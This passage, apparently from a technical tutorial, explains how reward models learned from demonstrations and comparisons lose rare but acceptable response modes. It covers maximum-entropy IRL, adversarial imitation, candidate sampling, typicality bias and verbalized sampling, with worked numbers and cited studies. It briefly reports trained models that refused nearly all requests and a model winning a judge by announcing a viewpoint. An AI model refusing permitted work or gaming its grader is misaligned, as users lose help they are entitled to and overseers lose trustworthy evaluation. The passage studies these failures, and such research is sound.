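The name comes from an older way of stating the problem, which describes each response by a few measurable features, such as whether it names a hazard. Among all the policies whose average features match those of the demonstrations, the goal is to find the one with the highest entropy, which spreads its choices most widely. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that this is the dual of maximising the likelihood when the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Later methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network.

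The likelihood removes much of the ambiguity. A reward of zero for everything now predicts that all responses are equally common, which is a poor fit for demonstrations dominated by A. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions. In tasks with several steps, as Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Imitation*, the reward is also unique only up to "potential-based shaping", which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which policy is best.

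### Seven demonstrations of A, three of B and none of C

Suppose ten writers answer the cleaning question. Seven list the hazards (A), three ask what the user has at home (B), and nobody gives the short rule (C). All three approaches are equally good. Treating each mode as one response, the quantity to maximise is

$$\ell = 0.7\,r_A+0.3\,r_B-\log\left(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}\right)$$

Its derivative with respect to each score is the mode's share of the demonstrations minus the share that the reward function predicts. For A and B the derivative reaches zero when the predicted shares stand at seven to three, which gives

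$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{7}{3}\approx 0.85$$

Li and colleagues derive the general rule that, when every response has its own free score, the fitted gap between two responses' scores is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their counts. A's lead of 0.85 therefore measures its popularity among writers, but a developer who uses the reward function as a grader will read it as a measure of quality.

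For C the derivative is −*P*(C), which is negative however low the score already is, so the best value of *r*_C is minus infinity. But the benefit of lowering it soon becomes tiny. The loss, which is the likelihood with its sign reversed, is 0.701 when C scores two points below A, 0.616 at five points and 0.611 at ten.

In practice, a limit on training time, a penalty on large scores or something similar stops C's score from falling further. With a penalty of 0.005 times the sum of the squared scores, C ends 3.5 points below A. With a penalty a tenth as strong, it ends 5.4 points below. C's score then depends on the chosen limit or penalty and carries no information about C. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) report in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that the loss in DeepIRL, a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL, has no lower bound. They couldn't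 train DeepIRL until it converged, so they tried several fixed amounts of training and kept the best.

The algorithm's conclusion follows from its assumptions. If writers chose in proportion to *e* to the power of the reward, and the three modes were equally good, C would be absent from all ten demonstrations only 1.7 per cent of the time, so its absence would be strong evidence that it is worse. But writers also follow habit, training and whatever acceptable answer comes to mind first. If only one writer in 20 thinks of C, it will be absent from all ten demonstrations at least 60 per cent of the time, however good it is.

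A single demonstration of C would stop its inferred reward from falling without limit. With seven demonstrations of A, three of B and one of C, C scores ln 7, or 1.95 points, below A. That is still too low if the answers are equally good. A developer who knows the modes can correct this by weighting the demonstrations so that each acceptable mode counts equally, but this only works for modes with at least one demonstration.

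Real reward models share parameters across responses instead of storing a separate score for each mode, so C may score higher because it is accurate, as A and B are, or lower because it is short. Ten demonstrations of A and B don't determine which will happen.

Even the modest gap between A and B can have a large effect later. Suppose the developer fine-tunes a model on the ten demonstrations, so that it produces A and B in a ratio of seven to three, and then trains it against the inferred reward with the KL penalty described earlier and β at 0.1. Both the starting model and the reward now favour A because it was more common in the demonstrations. Together they reduce B's share from 30 per cent to about one response in 11,000.

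### Is inverse reinforcement learning mode-seeking?

Maximum-entropy IRL is mode-covering, although people often describe IRL as mode-seeking and the example seems to support that description. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence from the demonstrations to the predicted distribution, because the two differ only by a constant. Forward KL penalises missing a demonstrated mode, so the method has to keep B. It loses C because C isn't in the data.

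Several different faults can make an IRL system settle on one mode, and not all of them damage the reward function.

| Fault | Effect on the policy | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations leave out a mode or show it rarely | Produces it rarely or never | Scores it too low |
| The training objective behaves like reverse KL | May settle on one demonstrated mode | May still favour the other demonstrated modes |
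| The policy is too simple to hold several modes | Picks one mode or averages them | Suffers indirectly, if training relies on samples from the policy |
| The reward function is too simple to have several peaks | Follows the faulty reward | May score a point between the modes highest |

Adversarial imitation is the main source of reverse-KL behaviour. It trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the policy's responses from the demonstrations. The policy learns to produce responses that the discriminator mistakes for demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the reward that comes out of this contest. If *D* is the discriminator's probability that a response is a demonstration, then the reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*). For a perfect discriminator that equals

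$$r(y\mid x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

This reward depends on what the policy currently does. Suppose the policy answers in mode A 90 per cent of the time and in modes B and C 5 per cent each, while the demonstrations are still 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. A scores ln(0.7/0.9), or −0.25, and B scores ln(0.3/0.05), or 1.79. B scores higher, despite being the rarer mode, because the policy produces it much less often than the demonstrators did. C's score falls without limit because the only examples of C come from the policy. Adversarial training therefore penalises an acceptable mode that no demonstrator used.

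Once the policy matches the demonstrations, A and B both score zero, so the discriminator is of little use for grading behaviour afterwards. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) avoids this by building the policy's probabilities into the discriminator, so that the part left to learn is the log-density of the demonstrations. A then scores 0.85 higher than B again.

Adversarial methods also differ in which divergence they minimise. Sun and van der Schaar's survey lists reverse KL for AIRL, forward KL for a variant called FAIRL, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known method of the family. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, so it stays finite when either one misses something the other contains. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning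 as f-Divergence Minimization*, also derive the Jensen-Shannon result for GAIL, and show that behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions, minimises forward KL.

### Two peaks and one bell curve

The choice of divergence matters most when the policy is too simple to fit the data. Suppose an obstacle is at position 0. Half the drivers pass it near −2 and half near +2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, but the learner can represent only a single bell curve.

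| Fitted curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Centred at 0, standard deviation 2.06 | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Centred at −2, standard deviation 0.5 | 15.3 | 0.69 |

Minimising forward KL gives the wide curve, which has the same mean and variance as the data. It is highest at 0, where the obstacle is, and about 37 per cent of its samples land between −1 and 1, where only 2 per cent of the drivers go. Minimising reverse KL gives a curve that covers a single peak. Its reverse KL divergence from the data is ln 2, or 0.69, because it puts twice as much probability on that side as the drivers do. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the difference between the two methods disappears when the learner can represent both peaks.

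The same example shows how a reward function that is too simple can fail. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so fitting the wide curve amounts to maximum-entropy IRL with a reward that can have only one peak. Under that reward, driving into the obstacle scores 0.47 points higher than passing it on either side.

A language model is much less likely to average A and B in this way because it gives each possible next word its own probability and can start a response as either one. The risk is greater for a simple scoring function that has to place very different responses on one smooth scale.

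### When one mode is enough

Ke and colleagues argue that for many tasks a learner needs only one of the demonstrated modes. For example, a car can get past an obstacle by always passing it on the left. They consider missing the other modes a predictable and safe kind of failure, because the learner stays close to something an expert did, so they recommend reverse KL.

Their smallest test has three actions. The expert picks *a* and *b* equally often and never picks *c*. The learner can follow policy A, which always picks *a*, policy B, which always picks *b*, or policy M, which in this example picks *c* 80 per cent of the time and *a* and *b* 10 per cent each. Minimising forward KL still selects M, with a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61, because A and B each miss an action the expert uses, which makes their divergence infinite. Minimising reverse KL selects A or B, which each have a divergence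 of 0.69, while M's is infinite. Minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence also selects A or B (0.22 against 0.42 for M), but it selects M if M picks *c* only 40 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally between *a* and *b*.

Ke and colleagues saw the same pattern on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square. The best policy under reverse KL followed one of the expert's routes, while the other two divergences selected a policy that interpolated between the routes. Their larger experiments, on simulated robots, don't test whether reverse KL favours one mode, because the demonstrations came from trained policies that each had a single mode, and the researchers had to mix in some of the true reward to make training reliable. Training with reverse KL led to higher final rewards than GAIL on three of the six robots and about the same on the others.

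The argument is sound for a policy, which needs only one way past the obstacle. It doesn't apply to a grader, because a grader has to score whatever another policy does, including passing on the other side. A grader that has learned only that passing on the left is good has no basis for ranking a safe pass on the right above a crash. In the cleaning question, a grader that recognises only A can't reliably separate B and C from D, which is falsely reassuring.

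A policy that has learned only one mode can also fail when circumstances change. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) gives the example of a route that later becomes blocked. If the reward function rewards several routes, a new policy can learn to take one that is still open.

### Giving each mode its own reward function

One remedy is to assume that the demonstrators had different aims and fit a separate reward function for each aim. *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (Hsiao, Kuo and Sun, 2019) describes earlier work that does this with expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting data from several unlabelled groups. This method can be combined with maximum-entropy IRL.

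1. Start with several different reward functions and give each a weight, which stands for the share of demonstrators who follow it.
2. For each demonstrator, calculate the probability that each reward function produced their demonstrations.
3. Refit each reward function, counting every demonstration in proportion to that probability, and set the weights to the average probabilities.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

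If the method succeeds on the cleaning question, it produces one function that favours A, with a weight of 0.7, and another that favours B, with a weight of 0.3. Popularity then affects only the weights, not the scores. A developer could shift each function's scores so that the highest is zero, then grade a response by its best score under any function, which would give A and B the same grade. A group of careless demonstrators would also get its own function, so somebody has to inspect the groups first.

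The method needs several demonstrations from each person to separate the modes. Suppose it fits two reward functions that start with equal weights. The first initially gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Ten writers provide one answer each, seven of them A and three B. The algorithm assigns each A answer to the first function with probability 0.73 and each B answer with probability 0.22. After one round of refitting, the combined prediction is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. This matches the data, so the algorithm stops with the modes still mixed. The first function now gives A a probability of 0.88, and the second gives it 0.45.

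If each writer instead answers five similar questions in their usual way, the same starting point assigns each A writer to the first function with probability 0.99 and each B writer with probability 0.002. Further rounds soon separate the two groups almost completely. This analysis requires a record of who wrote each demonstration, which takes very little effort to keep. It does not help with C, which every function still scores as low as its training allows.

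### Adding a code for the type of behaviour

A single policy can also represent several modes if it receives an extra input, usually called a latent code, that specifies which one to produce. Hsiao and colleagues train an encoder and a policy together. The encoder assigns each whole demonstration to one of a fixed number of categories. The policy receives this category along with the current situation and is trained to reproduce the demonstrated actions. A penalty keeps the encoder's categories close to a distribution chosen in advance. The demonstrations need no labels, and after training a user can select a mode by supplying its category.

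They tested this on a simulated robot arm with four targets and 600 demonstrations of reaching each one. Ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded in 33 per cent of 400 trials, and 98 of its 133 successes reached the same target. The version with four categories succeeded in 98 per cent of trials, and each category corresponded to one target. A version with a continuous code drawn at random succeeded in 50 per cent.

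Ordinary cloning most likely favoured one target because the policy had no way to represent four different movements separately. Missing demonstrations can't be the cause, since the training data was perfectly balanced, and neither can a mode-seeking objective, since cloning minimises forward KL.

Hsiao and colleagues learn a policy but not a reward function. A developer could turn the policy into a grader by scoring each response according to its probability under the category that fits it best, though Hsiao and colleagues did not test this. They also describe versions of GAIL that give the policy a code and reward it when an observer could infer the code from its actions, which stops the policy from ignoring the code. Ke and colleagues object that recovering every mode this way becomes very slow when there are many.

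### Building the reward from a series of classifiers

Versatile IRL, the method of Freymuth and colleagues, learns one reward function with several peaks. It begins with a rough reward and draws samples that approximate the behaviour this reward would produce. A classifier then learns to separate the samples from the demonstrations. Its output estimates the logarithm of how much more common each behaviour is among the demonstrations, which is exactly the correction that the current reward needs. The algorithm adds the correction and repeats the process with a new classifier. The final reward is the starting reward plus all the corrections:

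$$R(y)=\log q_0(y)+\phi_0(y)+\phi_1(y)+\dots+\phi_{T-1}(y)$$

A demonstrated mode that the current reward neglects gets a large positive correction, so the summed reward should eventually include it. This works only if the classifier is trained on examples from that region. Half of the samples therefore come from a smoothed copy of the demonstrations, which covers every demonstrated mode even when the policy doesn't.

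In one test, the target reward had up to 50 peaks on a plane. Versatile IRL handled a growing number of peaks better than the two baselines with the same number of policy components. Another test used five-segment paths, with many equally efficient routes. The researchers learned a reward using a policy with ten components, then trained a new policy with 25 components on that reward. The new policy found routes the first had not explored. When they repeated this with an adversarial baseline they had adapted to handle several modes, the second policy mostly kept to routes the first had already found.

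That result distinguishes the quality of the reward from the quality of the policy more clearly than most. Both ten-component policies were varied and precise, but only one of the two rewards was useful beyond them. However, both tasks are small simulations, and the reward still estimates the log-density of the demonstrations, so it naturally prefers denser modes, as Freymuth and colleagues note. On the cleaning question, it would score A 0.85 points above B, as ordinary maximum-entropy IRL does.

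### Rewards from a language model's demonstrations

Language model developers normally use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning applied to text. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) presents Alignment from Demonstrations, a method that also extracts a reward model from the demonstrations. Because adversarial training is unstable and computationally demanding, the method instead trains a classifier once on fixed sets of positive and negative examples and uses its output as the reward.

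If the demonstrations are the positives and the original model's responses are the negatives, the classifier can succeed by recognising who wrote a response, because the demonstrations usually come from people or from a stronger model. A policy trained on its scores will then learn to imitate superficial marks of authorship. Taking the positives from the fine-tuned model avoids this, because both sets then come from versions of the same model, but it creates a different problem when the demonstrations lack a mode. Suppose that fine-tuning on demonstrations without C changes the model's answers to the cleaning question as follows.

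| Response | Share before fine-tuning | Share after | Reward, ln(after/before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 69% | 0.32 |
| B | 30% | 29% | −0.03 |
| C | 15% | 1% | −2.71 |
| D | 5% | 1% | −1.61 |

A perfect classifier gives the rewards in the last column. Such a reward measures how much fine-tuning changed the frequency of a response, as these invented numbers illustrate. C, a good answer that the original model gave fairly often, scores more than a point below D, a dangerous answer.

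*Beyond Imitation* obtains a reward from fine-tuning without training a classifier. It proves that supervised fine-tuning is mathematically equivalent to a form of IRL, so the fine-tuned model already contains a reward for each token, the word or part of a word that the model generates at each step. If *V*(*s*) is the value of continuing from the text so far, then the log-probability of the next token is

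$$\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

When we add these terms over a whole response, every intermediate value cancels, so the total reward is the response's log-probability plus a number that depends only on the prompt. As in the one-step example, if the fine-tuned model has learned the demonstrators' proportions, A scores 0.85 points above B, and C scores very low.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short responses. To correct for this, the method subtracts the log-probability that the model gave each token halfway through fine-tuning. The result is another ratio of later to earlier probabilities, and it penalises anything that the second half of fine-tuning made less likely.

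The researchers fine-tuned four base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with the recovered reward. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the resulting models to the fine-tuned ones in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons across three sets of prompts. The figure was 40 to 51 per cent without the halfway correction. Demonstrations contain useful information that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't fully use, but win rates measure quality and don't show whether the models lost any modes.

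*Beyond Imitation* also proves that, for a suitably regularised reward, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the policy's distance from the demonstrators' behaviour. The theorem does not protect C, because a policy that copies demonstrators who never use C has no error by this measure.

### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

Comparisons can supply the evidence about C that demonstrations lack, provided that labellers get to see it. The standard recipe uses the two kinds of data in separate stages. Li and colleagues instead fit one reward function to both at once, by maximising

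$$L=w\,L_{\text{demo}}+L_{\text{compare}}$$

where *L*_demo is the likelihood from maximum-entropy IRL, *L*_compare is the Bradley-Terry likelihood and *w* sets their balance. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current reward and adjusting the reward. Each adjustment raises the score of a demonstration, lowers the score of a response sampled from the policy, and widens the gap between the winner and loser of a comparison.

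The order of the training steps makes a large difference to a missing mode. In the standard recipe, a response's final probability is proportional to its probability after fine-tuning multiplied by a factor from the comparisons. If fine-tuning has reduced C's probability to zero, no factor can restore it. A real language model will leave C some small probability, but if labellers judge C only as good as A, the comparisons won't raise it relative to A.

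With joint fitting, the comparisons directly oppose the downward pull of the demonstrations. If we add ten evenly split comparisons for each pair of modes to the ten demonstrations of the cleaning question, C's reward settles 0.66 points below A's instead of falling without limit, and A's lead over B shrinks from 0.85 to 0.36. The policy that matches this reward produces A 45 per cent of the time, B 32 per cent and C 23 per cent.

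Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with 50 possible actions. The true rewards are nearly equal, ranging from about 0.193 to 0.199, so each action should have a probability of about 2 per cent. They drew 2,000 demonstrations from actions 1 to 45 only, and 200 comparisons for every pair of the 50 actions. Fine-tuning gave no probability to the five actions missing from the demonstrations, and the standard recipe couldn't restore them, but joint fitting did not have this problem.

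The example makes favourable assumptions about the comparisons. There are 200 for each of 1,225 pairs, or 245,000 in total, which is more than 120 per demonstration, and they cover exactly the actions that the demonstrations leave out. By the same equations, the missing actions end at about 1.97 per cent each. With only two comparisons per pair, they would end at about 0.9 per cent each, less than half their proper share. If the comparisons had missed the same actions as the demonstrations, joint fitting could not have corrected the error.

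Joint training also gave better results than the standard recipe on language models. With 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, a jointly trained model of 1 billion parameters received an average score of 1.17 from an independent reward model, compared with 0.71 for the standard recipe. For models of 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known answers. Average accuracy rose from 71.2 to 72.6 per cent, entirely because of reasoning questions, where it rose from 69.2 to 76.8 per cent. On safety questions it rose only from 63.7 to 64.0 per cent. The 50-action example remains the only direct evidence here that joint training recovers missing modes.

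LEOPARD, the method of Brown and colleagues, combines the same kinds of data by turning everything into rankings. It ranks each good demonstration above everything that the policy has produced so far, and it also accepts demonstrations of bad behaviour, which it ranks below the policy's output. For a response *y*, the model's probability of choosing it over all the responses ranked below it is

$$\frac{e^{\,r(y)}}{e^{\,r(y)}+\sum_{y'\text{ below }y}e^{\,r(y')}}$$

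If the policy produces C, this method unfairly ranks it below A and B, but ranks it above D if someone has supplied D as a bad demonstration. A few bad demonstrations can stop the reward model from scoring everything unfamiliar as equally bad. The method assumes that the policy always does better than the bad demonstrations. This assumption can fail early in training, and the researchers had to relax it for one task.

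Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated control tasks, with artificial feedback generated from the true reward. On all four, it outperformed IRL followed by training on preferences. The best mixture of feedback varied by task. Good demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, good demonstrations with preferences on one, and the full mixture, including bad demonstrations, on one. The researchers suggest that the method would also suit language models but did not test it on any.

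## Choosing the responses that people compare

A comparison gives direct evidence about two modes only if both are among the candidates. Labellers can't show that they prefer a short rule with a poison-control contact if every candidate is a list of hazards. Developers usually get candidates by sampling one model several times or several models once each, which often produces variants of a single mode.

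Suppose a trained model answers the cleaning question in mode A 90 per cent of the time, B 9 per cent and C 1 per cent. Four independent responses all belong to one mode 66 per cent of the time, and only 4 per cent of such sets contain C. A developer who pays for judgements on 10,000 sets learns nothing directly about C from about 9,600 of them. Including responses from other models helps only if some of those models use C more often.

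Real models can be more repetitive than this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that more than 94 per cent of calls returned the same option in tests with prompts for which every option should come up equally often. Developers can flatten the model's probabilities before each draw by raising the temperature, but on some prompts the favoured option led by more than 14 nats, or odds of about 1.2 million to one. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would halve that lead to 7 nats, which is still about 1,100 to one.

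### A survey of 15,000 people and 21 models

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on candidate sets. It compares what people choose with what models generate, measuring both on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as individual autonomy.

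The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers hand-picked the other three, one for each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. About 70 per cent of the response sets used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

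Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5, and the traditional or survival one 0. Each person's position was the average of their scores. Positions varied widely within every country but differed little between the five countries.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. It had agreed with the researchers' labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, almost all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. They did so less consistently in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

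Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that the models' English responses match only 41 per cent of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each of two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The result is easy to overinterpret because much of the evidence that people like the usual answer is missing. The scores leave out every time someone chose the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent.

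The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. An American who saw 20 prompts would have made about 14 choices on the two dimensions together, and fewer than six would remain after the exclusion. With about three choices behind each score, chance alone would spread out the scores of people with identical tastes. When the researchers put the default answers back, the scores shifted towards self-expression, although people remained evenly spread between traditional and secular-rational values.

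The figures for candidate sets don't depend on those personal scores. Labellers usually see at most four responses, so the researchers checked how often a set of four included each kind of response. With independent sampling, an average of 15 per cent of sets across the models contained a traditional response, and 30 per cent contained a survival response. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect.

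If every prompt had the same chance of a traditional response, 15 per cent coverage would mean that about one response in 25 was traditional. A developer would then need about 23 independent samples per prompt to reach 60 per cent coverage. If the chance differs between prompts, the developer would need more samples.

### Asking for all the responses at once

Zhang, Milli and colleagues reached 60 per cent with four responses by changing the request. They instructed one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to mark where each began. The model writes the four in sequence, so the earlier responses can influence the later ones. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of survival values rose to 53 per cent, although the instruction named none of the four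 values.

One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When GPT-4o was sampled four times independently, it began every answer with "Of course!" and asked some version of what was on the user's mind. When it was asked for four answers at once, it offered to talk through the task in one, suggested that the user spend five minutes on the task in another, and defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation in a third.

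Negative correlation can't account for the whole improvement. If a mode's overall share of the responses to each prompt stays the same, coverage is highest when no set of four contains the mode twice. That coverage is at most 1.46 times what independent sampling gives, which would raise traditional responses from 15 to 22 per cent and survival responses from 30 to 44. The instruction must therefore also have made the model produce these responses more often.

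The candidate set by design no longer represents the model's normal output, but the reward model will later score responses written without the special instruction. The labels are therefore most useful if each candidate resembles what the policy would normally write in the same mode.

### Training on three versions of the same data

The researchers tested whether the candidate sets affect what a model can learn. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from many countries discussed value-laden subjects with 21 models. The three versions of the data they made differed only in the candidate responses. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B generated each response independently. The second kept PRISM's original responses from the 21 models. In the third, Llama generated each set of four responses together.

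GPT-4o then chose the response in each set that best expressed one of the four values. The researchers trained two Llama models towards each value with four methods:

- Prompt steering puts ten prompts and their preferred responses in the model's instructions.
- Supervised fine-tuning uses the preferred responses as demonstrations.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.
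- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. Here its reward came from the judge, which compared each new response with one from the dataset.

Finally, the judge compared each trained model with the original on 608 unseen prompts. The table gives the win rates for the 8-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning and DPO. A win rate of 50 per cent means no change.

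| Value that the judge favoured | One model, independent samples | 21 models | One model, four at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using 21 models helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but much less than using one model with the new instruction. Across the three methods that change the model's weights, the new candidates gave win rates of 70 to 88 per cent for those two values. Win rates for secular-rational values were lower, at 55 to 70 per cent. When the researchers steered the smaller model towards survival values by prompting, however, examples from the 21 models did better than the new candidates, with a win rate of 49 per cent compared with 43.

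The comparison is less even for GRPO, because the researchers set the KL penalty separately for each dataset. With weak penalties, training towards traditional or survival values on the independently sampled data could make the model refuse requests, and some models trained on the original PRISM responses answered "no" to almost everything. Several models trained on the new candidates therefore had a weaker penalty, which let them move further from their starting point. Where the penalties were equal, models trained on the new candidates still had clearly higher win rates in most cases. For the smaller model and traditional values, the win rate was 51 per cent with independent samples and 83 per cent with the new candidates.

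Using one judge to label the data and to mark the results is less circular than it looks, because the experiment tests whether a model can learn whatever the judge prefers. With independently sampled candidates, the model mostly couldn't. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, the judge was right 86 per cent of the time on the traditional dimension and 78 per cent on the survival dimension, but its errors about traditional values don't change the finding that the model mostly failed to learn its preferences.

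The success of the new candidates is weaker evidence. A model can win by adopting phrases the judge associates with a value, and an example in the paper suggests that this happens. After prompt steering with the new candidates towards secular-rational values, the smaller model began an answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and described itself as a critical thinker. A reward model trained on such data might learn to reward responses for announcing a viewpoint.

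None of the four methods fits a separate reward model, so we can only infer that they would benefit one. It seems safe to infer that a reward model can't learn a preference from candidates that don't differ, but it is unclear how well it would score modes as users encounter them.

### When diversity is artificial

Two value dimensions don't cover all the ways answers differ, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that a dataset has a serious fault if models trained on it fail to learn even these broad, well-known differences, but that learning them doesn't show the dataset would support other distinctions. A, B and C, for instance, differ in form and in how they treat the user's situation, so an instruction to represent diverse values might produce four lists of hazards with different moral tones. A developer who wants C could ask for one of the four answers to be short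 enough to read in an emergency.

Asking for variety can also produce views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines coverage by comparing the set of perspectives that a model generates, *O*_M, with a set that people actually support, *O*_H:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|}$$

A model can raise this number by generating more views, and adding D carries no penalty, as with the diversity scores for demonstrations. The survey therefore recommends checking that the views are grounded as well as broad, and checking automated judges against human judgments, especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge.

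An unsupported response does less harm in comparisons than in demonstrations, because labellers can reject it. Rejecting D gives the reward model direct evidence against a fluent false reassurance. Too many implausible candidates would still waste labels and could make a weak answer in a rare mode look better than it is.

The researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Sixty-six per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At the start of each conversation, annotators chose among three responses that Llama had written together and one default response. Including the default seems wise, because it lets annotators compare the unusual modes with the model's usual answer. In later turns, Llama wrote all four responses using the new instruction. In that instruction, the researchers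 also told Llama to leave out openings of the form "From Y perspective", which should reduce the problem of announced viewpoints.

At least ten people judged the same candidate responses for 2,582 of the prompts, and annotators explained 44 per cent of their choices. These explanations can help a developer tell whether people chose a response for its approach or for something incidental, such as its length. However, all the annotators needed some English, and they were more educated than their countries' populations. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

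### A mode can be present and still lose

Getting C into the candidate set doesn't ensure a fair judgement of it. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge easily processed text more favourably. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators therefore favour conventional responses over equally good but less familiar ones, and call this typicality bias. Their model of the reward that preference data teach is

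$$r(x,y)=u(x,y)+\epsilon(x)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here *u* is the response's real usefulness, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The last term measures how typical the response is, using the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gives it. The strength of the bias is α. Substituting this reward into the exact solution of the penalised objective gives a policy proportional to

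$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\;e^{\,u(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several responses are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so training only raises their original probabilities to the power γ. If we treat each mode of the cleaning question as a single response and let α equal β, then γ is 2, and shares of 70, 25 and 5 per cent become 88, 11 and 0.5 per cent. C loses nine-tenths of its share even though the reward model has learned the annotators' preferences perfectly.

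To measure α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and were rated equally correct, then tested whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

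These estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so 0.57 can't be used directly as γ. A safer calculation uses the size of the measured effect. With the first base model, being one standard deviation more typical multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.42, which is a lead of 0.35 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. An equally correct response that was less typical by that amount would lose about 59 per cent of its comparisons. If C were one standard deviation less typical than A and B, a penalty with β at 0.1 would reduce its share from 5 per cent to about one response in 640.

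Of two equally correct responses, the more typical one may also be clearer or better organised, and raters who prefer it for those reasons aren't biased. This explanation is even harder to rule out in the researchers' tests on four further datasets, because they couldn't match the pairs on correctness. Across five base models, the preferred response was also the more probable one 52 to 62 per cent of the time. One of these datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters. The HelpSteer result makes some bias towards familiar text likely, but the size of that bias is uncertain.

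Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias, as Skobelev and colleagues also note, because it only makes the estimate of the same biased preference more precise. A developer could instead subtract an estimate of the typicality term from the fitted reward. That estimate would have to come from pairs matched for quality, since a flexible reward model can otherwise include typicality in its own score. Subtracting too much would penalise ordinary clear writing.

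### Asking for responses with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which changes what the model generates by asking it for, say, five responses and a probability for each. They reason that a model trained to give the most typical answer will do so for any request. When asked for a joke, it gives one familiar joke, but when asked for a distribution of jokes, its most typical answer contains several. The user can also ask for responses with probabilities below a threshold such as 0.10, which pushes the model towards rarer ones.

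The table shows average diversity on three writing tasks across the tested models. The score is 100 times one minus the average embedding similarity between responses.

| Task | One response per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for several responses at once, as in negatively correlated sampling, accounted for between 59 and 89 per cent of the improvement, and the probabilities accounted for the rest. Human raters also found the method's output more varied. On a scale from 1 to 4, their ratings for poems rose from 1.90 with single requests to 2.07 with lists and 2.39 with probabilities.

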